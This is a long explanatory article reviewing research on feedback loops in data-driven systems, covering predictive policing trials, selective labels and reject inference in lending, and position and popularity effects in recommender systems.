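The test for racial bias inside the boxes had little statistical power, so it could easily miss a real difference. In Southwest division, Black people accounted for 71 of 102 arrests (70%) in the analysts' boxes and 158 of 208 (76%) in the algorithm's. With counts that small, the true share in the algorithm's boxes could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than in the analysts'. The trial therefore gives no sign of a large racial shift, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

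Most of the researchers had ties to the product. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, three of their co-authors on the original trial were on its advisory board, and the other two worked for participating police forces. In the arrest study, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors were PredPol directors. Their caution about the trial's precision is more credible because it runs against that interest.

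### What these months of patrols cannot show about retraining

The Los Angeles software retrained daily on records that the patrols it guided could have affected, but we cannot tell from the trial how this retraining changed the forecasts.

All the records went into one database, whichever map officers had used, so the algorithm learned from algorithm days and analyst days together throughout the trial. The researchers had no version trained only on records free of the algorithm's influence to compare it with. The trial was also short compared with the year of data the model trained on. When the Foothill trial ended after 172 days, more than half of that data still came from before it started.

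Arrests are also the wrong outcome for testing whether the loop exists, because the model learned from recorded burglaries and car crimes. Doubling the arrests in a box would not change the next map unless the number of those recorded crimes also changed.

In the trial's Southwest division, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. This could be a sign of a loop, but stable crime patterns would produce the same persistence, as would any model that relies on a year of data. The algorithm's boxes contained 3.9% of the crime on days when officers there had its map, compared with 4.7% on days when they had the analyst's map. Mohler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that patrols suppressed some crime, but the difference is only 38 crimes against 46 and could be due to chance.

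They acknowledge that their model does not account for police intervention and suggest adding patrol times and locations to it in future.

A simulation can run hundreds of rounds of retraining, but researchers have to supply the number of records each patrol adds or removes, so the simulation cannot show whether any city's records changed that way.

### Pittsburgh and Philadelphia

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, had a better comparison group. They divided each of Pittsburgh's six police zones in half, chose one half at random to start, and alternated the halves every week for a year. Their models predicted hot spots in both halves, but the police received only the predictions for the half whose turn it was. Hot spots in the other half got ordinary policing.

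Officers spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day in each assigned hot spot. These squares had 24 fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults than the comparison squares, a reduction of 25.3%. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sign that crime had moved nearby.

In Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half hour after each one. City policy was for them to talk with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, while the Los Angeles officers chose their own tactics. The two arrest counts are not directly comparable, but the Pittsburgh results show that a force can send many patrols to predicted hot spots without generating many arrest records. How much patrols contribute to the loop therefore depends partly on the officers' instructions, which PredPol's formula leaves out.

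Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose to predict serious violent crime partly to limit feedback, since people usually report it whether or not police are present. This reduces the risk that patrols will add records, but patrols can still affect the data by preventing crimes. One of their models averaged the past year's violent crimes in each square. If patrols prevent a quarter of the violent crimes in a square, its average will understate the danger it would pose without patrols. Their other model, meant to detect temporary flare-ups, also used 911 calls, and Jabri's results suggest that patrols can increase some kinds of call.

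The flare-up model had the useful side effect of moving patrols around more. Over the year, its hot spots covered 9.0% of the city, compared with 1.8% for the simple average. This leaves fewer places unexamined, although the patrols went only where the model expected an increase.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested HunchLab, a rival product that combined past crimes with information such as household income and the locations of schools and bus stops. The experiment randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. One group had a marked car dedicated to the predicted squares, and another had an unmarked car. In the third group, officers only heard about the squares at roll-call, and the fourth had no access to the software.

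Property crime was 31% lower with marked cars, but the plausible range ran from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. There was too little crime to estimate the effect more precisely. Over three months, the five districts without the software recorded only 68 property crimes in and around the predicted squares during the trial's shifts. In the later phase on violent crime, they recorded 24.

The HunchLab team had also added a small random element to the choice of squares so that the same ones did not come up for days in a row, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. The randomness was a form of exploration, though nobody intended it to improve the data.

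The software's randomization would have been of limited use for correcting the records. The software randomized among the highest-ranked squares in each district, so it provided no information about squares with low predictions. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the randomization only as slight, but an analyst would need to know the probability of each choice to make the correction. None of these field studies describes a force that randomized patrols to keep its training data usable.

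### Who decides what becomes a crime record?

Developers argue that a harmful loop is unlikely when a model uses crimes reported by victims. Brantingham and colleagues accept that feedback could occur, but they say it would send patrols to places where residents are asking for police. They also ask whether a force would be negligent if it ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias. However, they warn that the results may not hold for models trained on arrests or on offences that officers pursue at their discretion.

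In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford reply that police discretion also affects victims' reports, because officers decide whether and how to record them. In a survey, more than a hundred retired senior New York officers said pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that PredPol's software used those assault records, but the example shows how police can misclassify a reported crime before any model uses it.

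"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" (Richardson et al., 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions where investigators or courts had documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing around the time the police were developing or using predictive software. In nine of them, police records from the period of misconduct were available to the software. It was harder to prove that the software used those records, because police forces and vendors disclosed so little, but the evidence was strongest in Chicago.

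This is good evidence that historical bias could enter the models but weak evidence of feedback, because nobody compared forecasts before and after retraining. The evidence on feedback itself supports the developers for burglary, robbery and assault, where Jabri found that patrols reduced the number of recorded crimes. It tends to support the critics for offences that officers detect themselves. Even without feedback, victims' reports can misdirect patrols if people in some districts report less of the crime they suffer, as the Bogotá simulation showed.

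Chicago also kept a list that scored individuals on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The research organisation RAND evaluated the first version and found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot, according to a summary by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. If later scores counted those arrests, the list could have reinforced itself, but an evaluation of one version cannot show whether it did.

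### Current use and regulation

Police forces have largely moved away from stand-alone forecasting products. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. PredPol later became Geolitica, whose clients have since moved to SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter), which bought HunchLab in 2018. According to the R Street Institute, forecasting is now part of larger products that may also include real-time surveillance. That makes it harder for outsiders to work out which prediction led to which patrol.

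There is still little independent evidence that the forecasts reduce crime. RAND's randomized evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Only six of the 161 studies screened in a 2024 review of place-based forecasting met its strictest standard, which required randomized field tests that measured whether crime had moved elsewhere.

In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned predicting criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. Forecasts like PredPol's do not fit that description because they score places. In 2024, some members of the US Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive tools until police forces could show they would not use them in discriminatory ways.

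Lawsuits have also ended some programmes. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, including children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run a similar programme.

### Which links have researchers established?

| Place | Did patrols change the records? | Did new records enter later forecasts? | Did retraining push patrols further the same way? | Did anyone measure the error against crime data the model had not influenced? |
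|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabri's unnamed city | Yes | Yes, by PredPol's design | Not tested | No |
| Los Angeles | Unclear | Yes, daily | Not tested | No |
| Pittsburgh | Yes | Yes, weekly | Not tested | No |
| Philadelphia | Unclear | Yes, as recent crime counts | Not tested | No |

These studies have therefore documented the first half of a loop in real police forces. For serious crime, the measured effect suggests a self-limiting loop. A runaway loop remains plausible for drug and traffic offences, but none of these studies has observed one. To observe one, researchers would need a force to log its patrols and randomly leave some predicted squares off the map. They could then train one forecast on all the records and another only on records from the unpatrolled squares, and check both against a survey of crime victims.

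## What do lenders fail to learn about the applicants they turn down?

Lenders have no equivalent of the crime victim surveys that police can check their records against, because a loan that was never made has no outcome to report. LendingClub, a US online lender, issued 53,367 loans in 2012 whose outcomes are now known, and 8,644 of them ended in default. It rejected 337,277 applications that same year, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid.

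Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem of selective labels for machine learning in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on an older version in medicine. Researchers can misjudge a diagnostic test if only the patients whom doctors chose for a definitive examination have a confirmed diagnosis.

Approving some applicants at random would supply the missing repayment data, but it costs money, and few lenders have done it. Their results give an unusually direct measure of what a model fails to learn when it is trained only on applicants it approved.

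### When the lender knows something the model does not

How much harm the missing outcomes do depends on why they are missing. Write $X$ for the facts the model has about an applicant, $y$ for whether the applicant would default, and $a$ for whether the lender approves the loan. Statisticians say outcomes are missing at random if

$$P(a = 1 \mid X, y) = P(a = 1 \mid X)$$

Rejected applicants' repayment outcomes are "missing at random" if, among applicants who look identical to the model, those who would default are as likely to get a loan as those who would repay. The name is misleading, since a bank that follows its scoring formula exactly meets this condition without any randomness. If a loan officer also acts on information that is relevant to repayment but unavailable to the model, the outcomes are "missing not at random".

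*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) uses the example of a county court judgment, a British court's order to pay a debt. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the model, but 20 of them have a judgment that only the loan officer sees. If 60% of those 20 would default and 10% of the other 80 would, the default rate for the whole group would be 20%. The officer rejects the 20, so the bank only has repayment records for the other 80, and the retrained model predicts a 10% default rate for all 100. If the bank later drops the officer and approves everyone, the default rate in this group rises from 10% to 20%.

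Adding court judgments to the model's data would keep its prediction for the 80 correct. But the bank would still have made no loans to people with judgments, so any prediction for them would be an extrapolation. Extrapolating works if one formula describes both approved and refused applicants. Banasik and Crook note that a model trained only on approved loans is then unbiased, though less precise. A lender with a hard cutoff cannot check whether one formula fits both groups. It also cannot tell from its own files whether its outcomes are missing at random, because a test would need the missing outcomes.

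### Monedo's random loans

Monedo, a financial technology company, made small consumer loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied 59,593 applications to the company, using 2,409 variables that ranged from stated income to the time an applicant took to fill in the form. Three of the five researchers were Monedo employees when they did the work. The company's scoring model accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047. Monedo approved the other 1,967 at random, without scoring them, so they included people it would normally have refused.

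A loan counted as bad if the borrower was delinquent for at least three months in a row. Of the loans Monedo accepted as usual, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those it granted at random. Using only the accepted loans to estimate how many applicants would go bad would therefore have given a figure 27 percentage points too low.

The bad rate among refused applicants has to be estimated from Monedo's acceptance rate, because the raw counts cannot reflect its usual mix of applicants. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had defaulted, the overall bad rate would have been only 58%, which is lower than the rate in the random sample. Kozodoi and colleagues give Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. At those rates, and if the random sample is typical, between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted. The model was therefore right about most of the people it turned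 away, but between 16% and 27% of them would have repaid.

Monedo's random loans make it possible to compare a model's record with cases the model had not selected, which none of the police studies could do. But the study does not follow successive versions of Monedo's live model, so its evidence on retraining comes from a simulation.

### Five hundred rounds of simulated lending

In each round of the simulation, 100 artificial people apply for a loan, and the lender approves 15. About 70 of the 100 would default. In the first round, the lender chooses applicants by a simple rule that stands in for a credit-bureau score, then trains a model on how those loans turned out. In every later round, the model picks the 15 applicants who look safest, and the lender retrains it on all the loans made so far.

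Because the applicants are artificial, Kozodoi and colleagues knew whether the refused ones would have repaid. They trained a second model on all the applicants and tested both models on 3,000 new ones. Their main measure was the bad rate among the applicants a model ranks as safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

When the lender tested its model on its own approved loans, the bad rate was about 1.4%, compared with 21% on the fresh applicants. The approved loans were a poor test because the model had already screened out nearly everyone who might have exposed its mistakes.

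The model trained on all applicants had a bad rate about six percentage points lower, on average, than the lender's model. It stopped improving after 100 rounds. The lender's model improved slowly as its loan records accumulated, but it still had not caught up after 500 rounds and about 7,500 loans. Retraining did not make the lender's model less accurate, so this is a persistent gap rather than a runaway feedback loop.

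Valdrighi and colleagues' extreme case showed that slow improvement is not guaranteed. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found that accuracy fell slightly as they trained loan models on data that left out refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues' result also depends on a fixed population, in which being refused never makes anyone a worse risk.

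### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders usually deal with the missing repayment data through reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to improve the model. The crudest method assumes that every refused applicant would have defaulted. Other methods use the existing model to label refused applicants, or give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble them.

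Most studies of reject inference have tested it on approved loans, though it is meant for rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues tested ten approaches on Monedo's random sample. Their table reports AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column shows the bad rate among the safest-looking applicants, the same measure used in the simulation.

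| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | Train on approved loans only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | Assume every one would default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | Recode the data so that approved borrowers resemble all applicants | 0.730 | 30.6% |
| Bivariate probit | Model approval and default jointly | 0.744 | 30.2% |
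| Credit-bureau labels | Label them by their outside credit rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | Label each one good or bad by the existing model's score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Model approval first, then default | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | Assign labels in proportion to an assumed default rate for each score range | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the wider population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
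| Bias-aware self-learning | Label only a selected few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Three of the methods did much worse than ignoring the rejects, and most of the rest made little difference. Kozodoi and colleagues developed the best one, bias-aware self-learning, by extending the method in their *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). It would prevent about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. The improvement passed their significance tests, but those tests repeatedly resampled the same 1,967 borrowers.

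The method first discards refused applicants who are too unlike the approved ones. A simple model scores a random selection of the rest and labels only those with the most extreme scores, marking more as bad than good. A more powerful model then trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until estimated performance stops improving.

Guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid can make the training data look representative without adding information about who repays. In the simulation, methods that labelled every refused applicant made the training data look almost exactly like the applicant population, but on most measures they did not reliably improve the predictions. The best versions labelled only about 3% to 9% of the refused applicants.

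*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) makes a similar case against a method that its author once helped to apply. It returns to a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted, and concludes that the bank's data cannot determine the bias that a 2013 analysis set out to correct. It also reports a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while recall, the share of relevant cases a model catches, collapses.

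A conference abstract, *Reject Inference* (2025), describes a field still split between people who attribute any benefit from reject inference to chance and people who see moderate gains. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, criticise blind extrapolation from approved to refused applicants and use outlier detection to choose whom to label. A shorter account of their method, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between standard accuracy and performance on measures designed for reject inference.

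Reject inference appeals to lenders partly because it leaves their existing process alone. Mirpourian (2024), in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, draws on work with more than ten lenders and says that changing how they assess credit often meets considerable resistance. But the matching technique Mirpourian recommends works only if the lender has recorded every relevant reason for its past decisions. It also needs overlap, meaning that similar applicants must have had some chance of both approval and refusal, and there is no overlap when a lender applies a fixed cutoff.

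Lenders can learn some real outcomes without making new loans, because some refused applicants borrow elsewhere and a credit bureau may know whether they repaid. Ash and Meester tried this with business leases in 2002. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) reports that it brought the estimated bad rate considerably closer to the true one. The method provides no outcomes for people whom every lender refused.

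### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Crook and Banasik had data that most researchers lack, from a British lender that occasionally accepted virtually all applicants, at its own expense, so that it could build models without reject inference. The lender still recorded which applicants it would normally have refused. The sample has 12,208 people who applied in 1997, and an account counted as bad if the lender sent it for debt recovery within a year.

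Training on every applicant's outcome barely improved the model. When tested on all applicants, a model trained only on those the lender would normally have accepted had an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.784 for one trained on everyone. Reweighting lowered the first model's AUC to 0.777. The lender normally accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of their loans went bad, so the loans it would ordinarily have made already included many failures to learn from.

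Banasik and Crook then asked what a stricter lender would have missed. They ranked the English and Welsh applicants with a model built on the Scottish ones and treated only the top fifth as accepted, then the top two-fifths, and so on.

| Share accepted | Correct predictions, tested on accepted applicants | Correct predictions, tested on all applicants | Same model, cutoff set using all applicants' repayment rate |
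|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |

The strictest lender would have believed that its model was right 89% of the time. Across all applicants, the model was right 70% of the time, barely better than the 67% from predicting that everyone would repay.

About two-thirds of the improvement available to that lender came from correcting the cutoff. To do this, it needed to know only the share of all applicants who would repay, which a modest random sample can estimate. Monedo's 1,967 random loans estimate that share to within about two percentage points, and even 200 would estimate it to within about seven.

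The same data show why reweighting helps less than hoped. With the top fifth accepted, only 167 approved applicants were similar enough to the 5,157 rejected applicants to represent them. Those 167 also repaid not much worse than other approved applicants, so giving them extra weight revealed little about very bad risks.

### Why better measurement paid more than better training

Kozodoi and colleagues also propose a way to test a model without making loans at random. It starts with approved borrowers, whose outcomes the lender knows, and adds refused applicants from the same period. If an earlier model put a refused applicant's risk at 70%, the method labels that person bad with 70% probability. It calculates the model's performance on the combined group, draws the labels again, and averages the results over many draws.

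Checked against the random sample, estimates of the model's AUC from approved loans alone were typically off by 0.123. The new method cut that error to 0.011 and reduced the typical error in the bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

Guessed outcomes help much more in testing the model than in training it. To improve the model, a lender must know which refused applicants would have repaid, whereas a rough estimate of how many would have repaid is very useful for testing it.

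The financial difference comes from choosing how many people to lend to. Let $A$ be the size of a loan, $i$ the interest, $PD$ the share of loans that go bad and $LGD$ the share of the money owed that the lender loses on a bad loan. Kozodoi and colleagues' formula for the average profit per loan simplifies to

$$\pi = A(1+i)(1 - PD \times LGD) - A$$

The paper assumes an average loan of 375 dollars, interest of 17.33% and, in its main example, a loss of half the money owed on each bad loan. A lender on these terms breaks even when about 30% of loans go bad. With the simulation's rates of bad loans, it would expect to earn 62 dollars a loan but actually earn 19. It would also be tempted to approve riskier applicants, because they would look profitable too.

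On these assumptions, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training adds 2.97 dollars of profit per loan and better testing adds 29.27. The second figure looks too high, since they also say that better testing adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about 21 dollars on a loan of this size. Either way, better testing adds much more than better training. The loan terms come from US market statistics, so these estimates don't describe Monedo's actual profits. At Monedo's 39% bad rate, the formula gives a loss of 21 dollars per ordinary loan.

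The doubly robust method, a standard technique that combines reweighting with predicted outcomes, had a typical error of 11.7 percentage points in the bad rate, three times the error from ignoring the rejects. The method normally works even if either the weights or the predictions are wrong. Here the lender had no outcomes for refused applicants, so both parts had to extrapolate from approved loans, and the 2,409 variables made the predictions even harder. The method also treats each loan separately, so it cannot estimate AUC, which depends on how borrowers rank against each other.

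### What a random loan costs

The same formula gives an average loss of about 80 dollars per random loan when 66% of them go bad. Monedo's whole random sample would have cost roughly 158,000 dollars, or 4 dollars for each of its ordinary loans. That is much less than the estimated gain from better testing, which is 21 dollars or more. Kozodoi and colleagues' testing method doesn't use random loans, but they needed some to show that it works.

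Exploring all the time would be harder to afford. In experiments on three real datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose the feedback loop at almost no cost. The cost would be higher with Monedo's bad rates. If Monedo accepted 30% of applicants, approving 2% to 5% of the others would cost between 5 and 12 dollars per ordinary loan. An ordinary loan with a 24% bad rate earns only about 12 dollars under the same assumptions, so approving 5% would use up the profit.

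In their experiments, accuracy was highest without exploration, even though exploration improved the quality of the rejections. A lender that judges its policy by accuracy might therefore never see a reason to explore. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how often a lender explores and how far below the cutoff it goes.

Monedo's random loans were used to evaluate models, not to train the methods in the table above, apart from some use of applicants' characteristics to calculate weights. In a side analysis, however, Kozodoi and colleagues trained a simple model on the random loans. It had about a twentieth as much data as the same kind of model trained on approved loans, but did better on all four of their measures. Part of its advantage may come from being tested on the same sample, since it could learn patterns peculiar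 to those borrowers. Even so, the result suggests that retraining on random approvals could improve a lender's model. None of these studies follows a lender that put such a model into use, and Banasik and Crook do not report what the British lender did with its data.

### Random approvals in South Africa

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a more cautious design that a South African lender tried in 2004. The lender's managers suspected that branch staff were refusing too many people. Loan officers sorted rejected first-time applicants into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. Software then randomly marked 325 of the marginal applicants "approved", with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest.

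The marginal loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones. The high interest rate helps explain the contrast with Monedo. These borrowers paid monthly interest of 11.75% on the original amount for four months, or 47% in all. At that rate, a lender that lost half the money owed on bad loans would break even if 64% of its loans went bad.

The data still had a gap, because officers had financial reasons to be careful and made loans to only 53% of the people the software approved. The lender therefore knew repayment outcomes for about 170 people, whom the officers had picked, perhaps for reasons missing from the file. It also learned nothing from the experiment about the 705 people who were ruled out. A bank holding company took over the lender before the results could change its policy, so this case also does not include retraining.

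Karlan and Zinman followed up with the applicants, which lenders rarely do. Six to twelve months later, those marked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those who stayed rejected and 6 points less likely to live in a household that had gone hungry, but they showed signs of more stress. Their credit scores were no worse after 15 to 27 months.

Those findings weaken the objection that random approvals push people into debt they cannot handle, but only for applicants close to the cutoff. At Monedo, two-thirds of the borrowers approved at random fell at least three months behind, and Kozodoi and colleagues do not report what happened to them afterward. Consent is also a problem, because the South African lender did not tell applicants that chance had played a part in its decision.

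Laws that cap interest rates also limit whom a lender can afford to approve at random. South Africa brought back some caps in 2007, after the experiment. Privacy rules may instead favor measuring a model on random loans, which requires data only from people who became customers. Reject inference requires a lender to keep files on people it refused, and Monedo's files included details of their bank transactions. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises difficult questions of privacy and consumer protection.

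## Do recommender systems narrow the data they learn from?

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or products each user sees, and usually in what order. It has the lender's problem on a much larger scale. An online store may stock a million products but show a shopper twenty, and its records don't show how that shopper would have reacted to the others. Clicks also depend partly on where an item appears on the page, which is a problem lenders don't have.

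### How a ranking learns from its own clicks

The platform logs which items it showed and which ones people clicked. It fits a model that predicts the chance of a click, sorts the items by that prediction, and shows the new order to the next visitors. Their clicks then become part of the training data for the next model.

Suppose a video site lists clip A first and clip B fifth. Every visitor sees A, and 10% of them click on it. Only 30% scroll far enough to see B, but 20% of those click on it. Out of 1,000 visits, A gets 100 clicks and B gets 60. A model fitted to clicks per visit therefore predicts 10% for A and 6% for B, so A stays on top, and retraining on the next 1,000 visits gives the same result. If the site had started with B on top and A fifth, B would have got 200 clicks and A 30, and that order would have lasted too. Both orders are stable points, so the initial order determines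 which clip stays on top, even though visitors who see B are twice as likely to click on it as visitors who see A.

The position effect means that clips in better positions get more clicks because of where they appear. The exposure effect means that a clip the site never shows gets no clicks, so the model learns nothing about it. The popularity effect compounds early luck, because a few chance clicks can move a clip to a better position, and a visible view count can attract still more people.

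### Position effects in search results

Good results usually appear near the top, so measuring how position affects clicks requires changing the order without regard to quality. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) did this with students' Google searches in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the order of the whole page for others. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked.

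Across the normal and swapped versions, students clicked on the top result alone 34 times and on the second alone twice when the judges preferred the top one. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked on the top one alone 15 times and on the second alone 9 times. Eye tracking in an earlier phase showed that students looked at the top two results about equally often, so visibility doesn't fully explain their preference for the top one. Joachims and colleagues attribute that preference to trust in Google. The phase that altered the results yielded usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students.

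The clicks still contained information about quality. When the results were shown in reverse order, the average clicked result moved down from position 2.66 to 4.03. Joachims and colleagues also found a better way to interpret clicks. If someone skips one result and clicks a lower one, the lower one is probably better. In the first phase, these comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 90%.

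Larger tests followed on commercial sites. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered a major search engine's rankings to measure the effect on clicks. The travel site Expedia put hotels in random order for about 30% of the searches in a dataset from 2012 and 2013. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of the randomly ordered searches. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.4%, and its chance of a booking by about 0.1 points, compared with an average of 0.27%.

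On Expedia, each step up the list added 0.19 percentage points to the click rate of a cheap hotel but less than 0.07 for an expensive one with otherwise average features. Hardt's proposed remedy, a penalty on large predictions, keeps the ranking right only if placement affects every item equally. A model that ignored position would overrate Expedia's cheap hotels because of the clicks they gained from being near the top.

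*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018), which uses the same experiment, found that a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked. Bookings per click should therefore be a training signal less biased by position than clicks, although they provide no information about hotels that nobody clicks on.

### Items that users never saw

Users may not see even the items that are on the page. In the Google study, students who clicked on the top result had looked at the fifth one beforehand only 9% of the time. A model that treats every unclicked result as a rejection would count the fifth result as rejected in all those searches, though the students had usually not looked at it before clicking.

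The data often do not record what the site showed users. *LoopMemGR* (2026), which describes a recommender that uses records of past exposure, notes that public datasets of the Amazon type list only what people interacted with. To fill the gap, its developers trained a stand-in recommender on half the users and had it generate lists that the other half might have seen. They labelled a listed item as skipped if it was not the user's next choice. This makes the data usable, but many of the "skipped" items may never have appeared on that person's screen.

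Random ordering solves only part of this problem. Expedia's dataset covers only the first page of results, so even the searches with randomly ordered results provide no information about hotels on later pages.

Gaps in what users were shown also distort comparisons between recommenders. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that tests on logged choices favour systems similar to the one that produced the log. Its example is MovieLens, a film site whose public data researchers use heavily. The site recommends films by finding patterns in what its users liked, so new systems that work the same way will probably look better on its data than they are.

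### Does early luck last?

To measure the effect of luck, researchers need to run the same market several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and their downloads measured each song's appeal. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

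In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them at random across the page.

The ordered chart resembles the urn model of policing, since each download improves a song's chance of getting the next one. But the songs' appeal limited the role of luck, so the best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking on the chart. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the reversal did not last for the market as a whole.

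In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a similar test on a working news site, randomly giving some of 101,281 comments a favourable or unfavourable first rating over five months. According to MIT News, a favourable first rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably and raised the comment's final average rating by 25%. Unfavourable first ratings had no lasting effect because enough later readers corrected them. Favourable ratings led to herding on topics such as politics and business, but not on economics or general news.

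That correction depended on people continuing to see the comment. If a recommender moves items with poor early ratings down the page, fewer people will see them and be able to correct a mistaken rating.

Both experiments tested how people respond to popularity, and neither involved retraining a model. The music chart followed a fixed rule, and the researchers assigned the first ratings at random. People can concentrate on a few hits by copying one another, so growing concentration is weak evidence of a data feedback loop. But a model trained on their choices would learn the resulting popularity as if it were quality.

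### Simulated recommenders that retrain

Chaney and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by simulating a platform whose recommenders learned from users' choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) later used a simulation built from real purchase and listening histories. Each group's results depend heavily on what it assumed about users.

| Assumption | Chaney and colleagues | Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) |
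|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 artificial people | 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, with simulated later choices |
| Tastes | Fixed | Change with the user's own history and with overall popularity |
| Repeat choices | Never | Allowed |
| Influence of recommendations | Higher-ranked items get more weight | Users choose from a recommended list of 20 with a set probability |
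| Retraining | Every round | Every month for two years |
| Comparison with a model trained once | Yes | No |

Chaney and colleagues measured how similar users' choices became by dividing the number of items two users had both chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared the result with the similarity that perfect recommendations would have produced, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

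When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more similar than their tastes justified, but this excess soon disappeared. With repeated retraining, the excess kept growing under every method except random recommendation, without making users better off. Users who got less out of the platform generally made choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour.

This is the most direct evidence that retraining itself narrows behaviour, but the comparison has two flaws. The model trained once learned from 50 rounds without recommendations, while the retrained model started with only 10 such rounds. The model trained once also could not recommend items added later, so users had to find them another way. A better control would have been a model retrained every round on choices that no recommender had influenced.

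The simulation also assumes that an item's position strongly affects whether users choose it. Each user picks the item with the highest value of $n^{-0.8} \times P$, where $n$ is the item's position and $P$ is how much the user expects to like it. A user will therefore choose the top item over the tenth unless they expect to like the tenth more than six times as much. First place gets about eight times the weight of fourteenth, whereas moving up 13 places on Expedia raised clicks by only about 40%. These figures do not measure exactly the same thing, and Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other position formulas. Still, narrowing on a real site could happen at a very different speed.

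Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders and varied how often users followed the recommendations. In the Amazon data, purchases were generally concentrated on fewer products when users followed recommendations more often. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all the sales. For the recommender that concentrated purchases most, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. The effect was much milder in the Last.fm data, where listening was least concentrated with a method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices.

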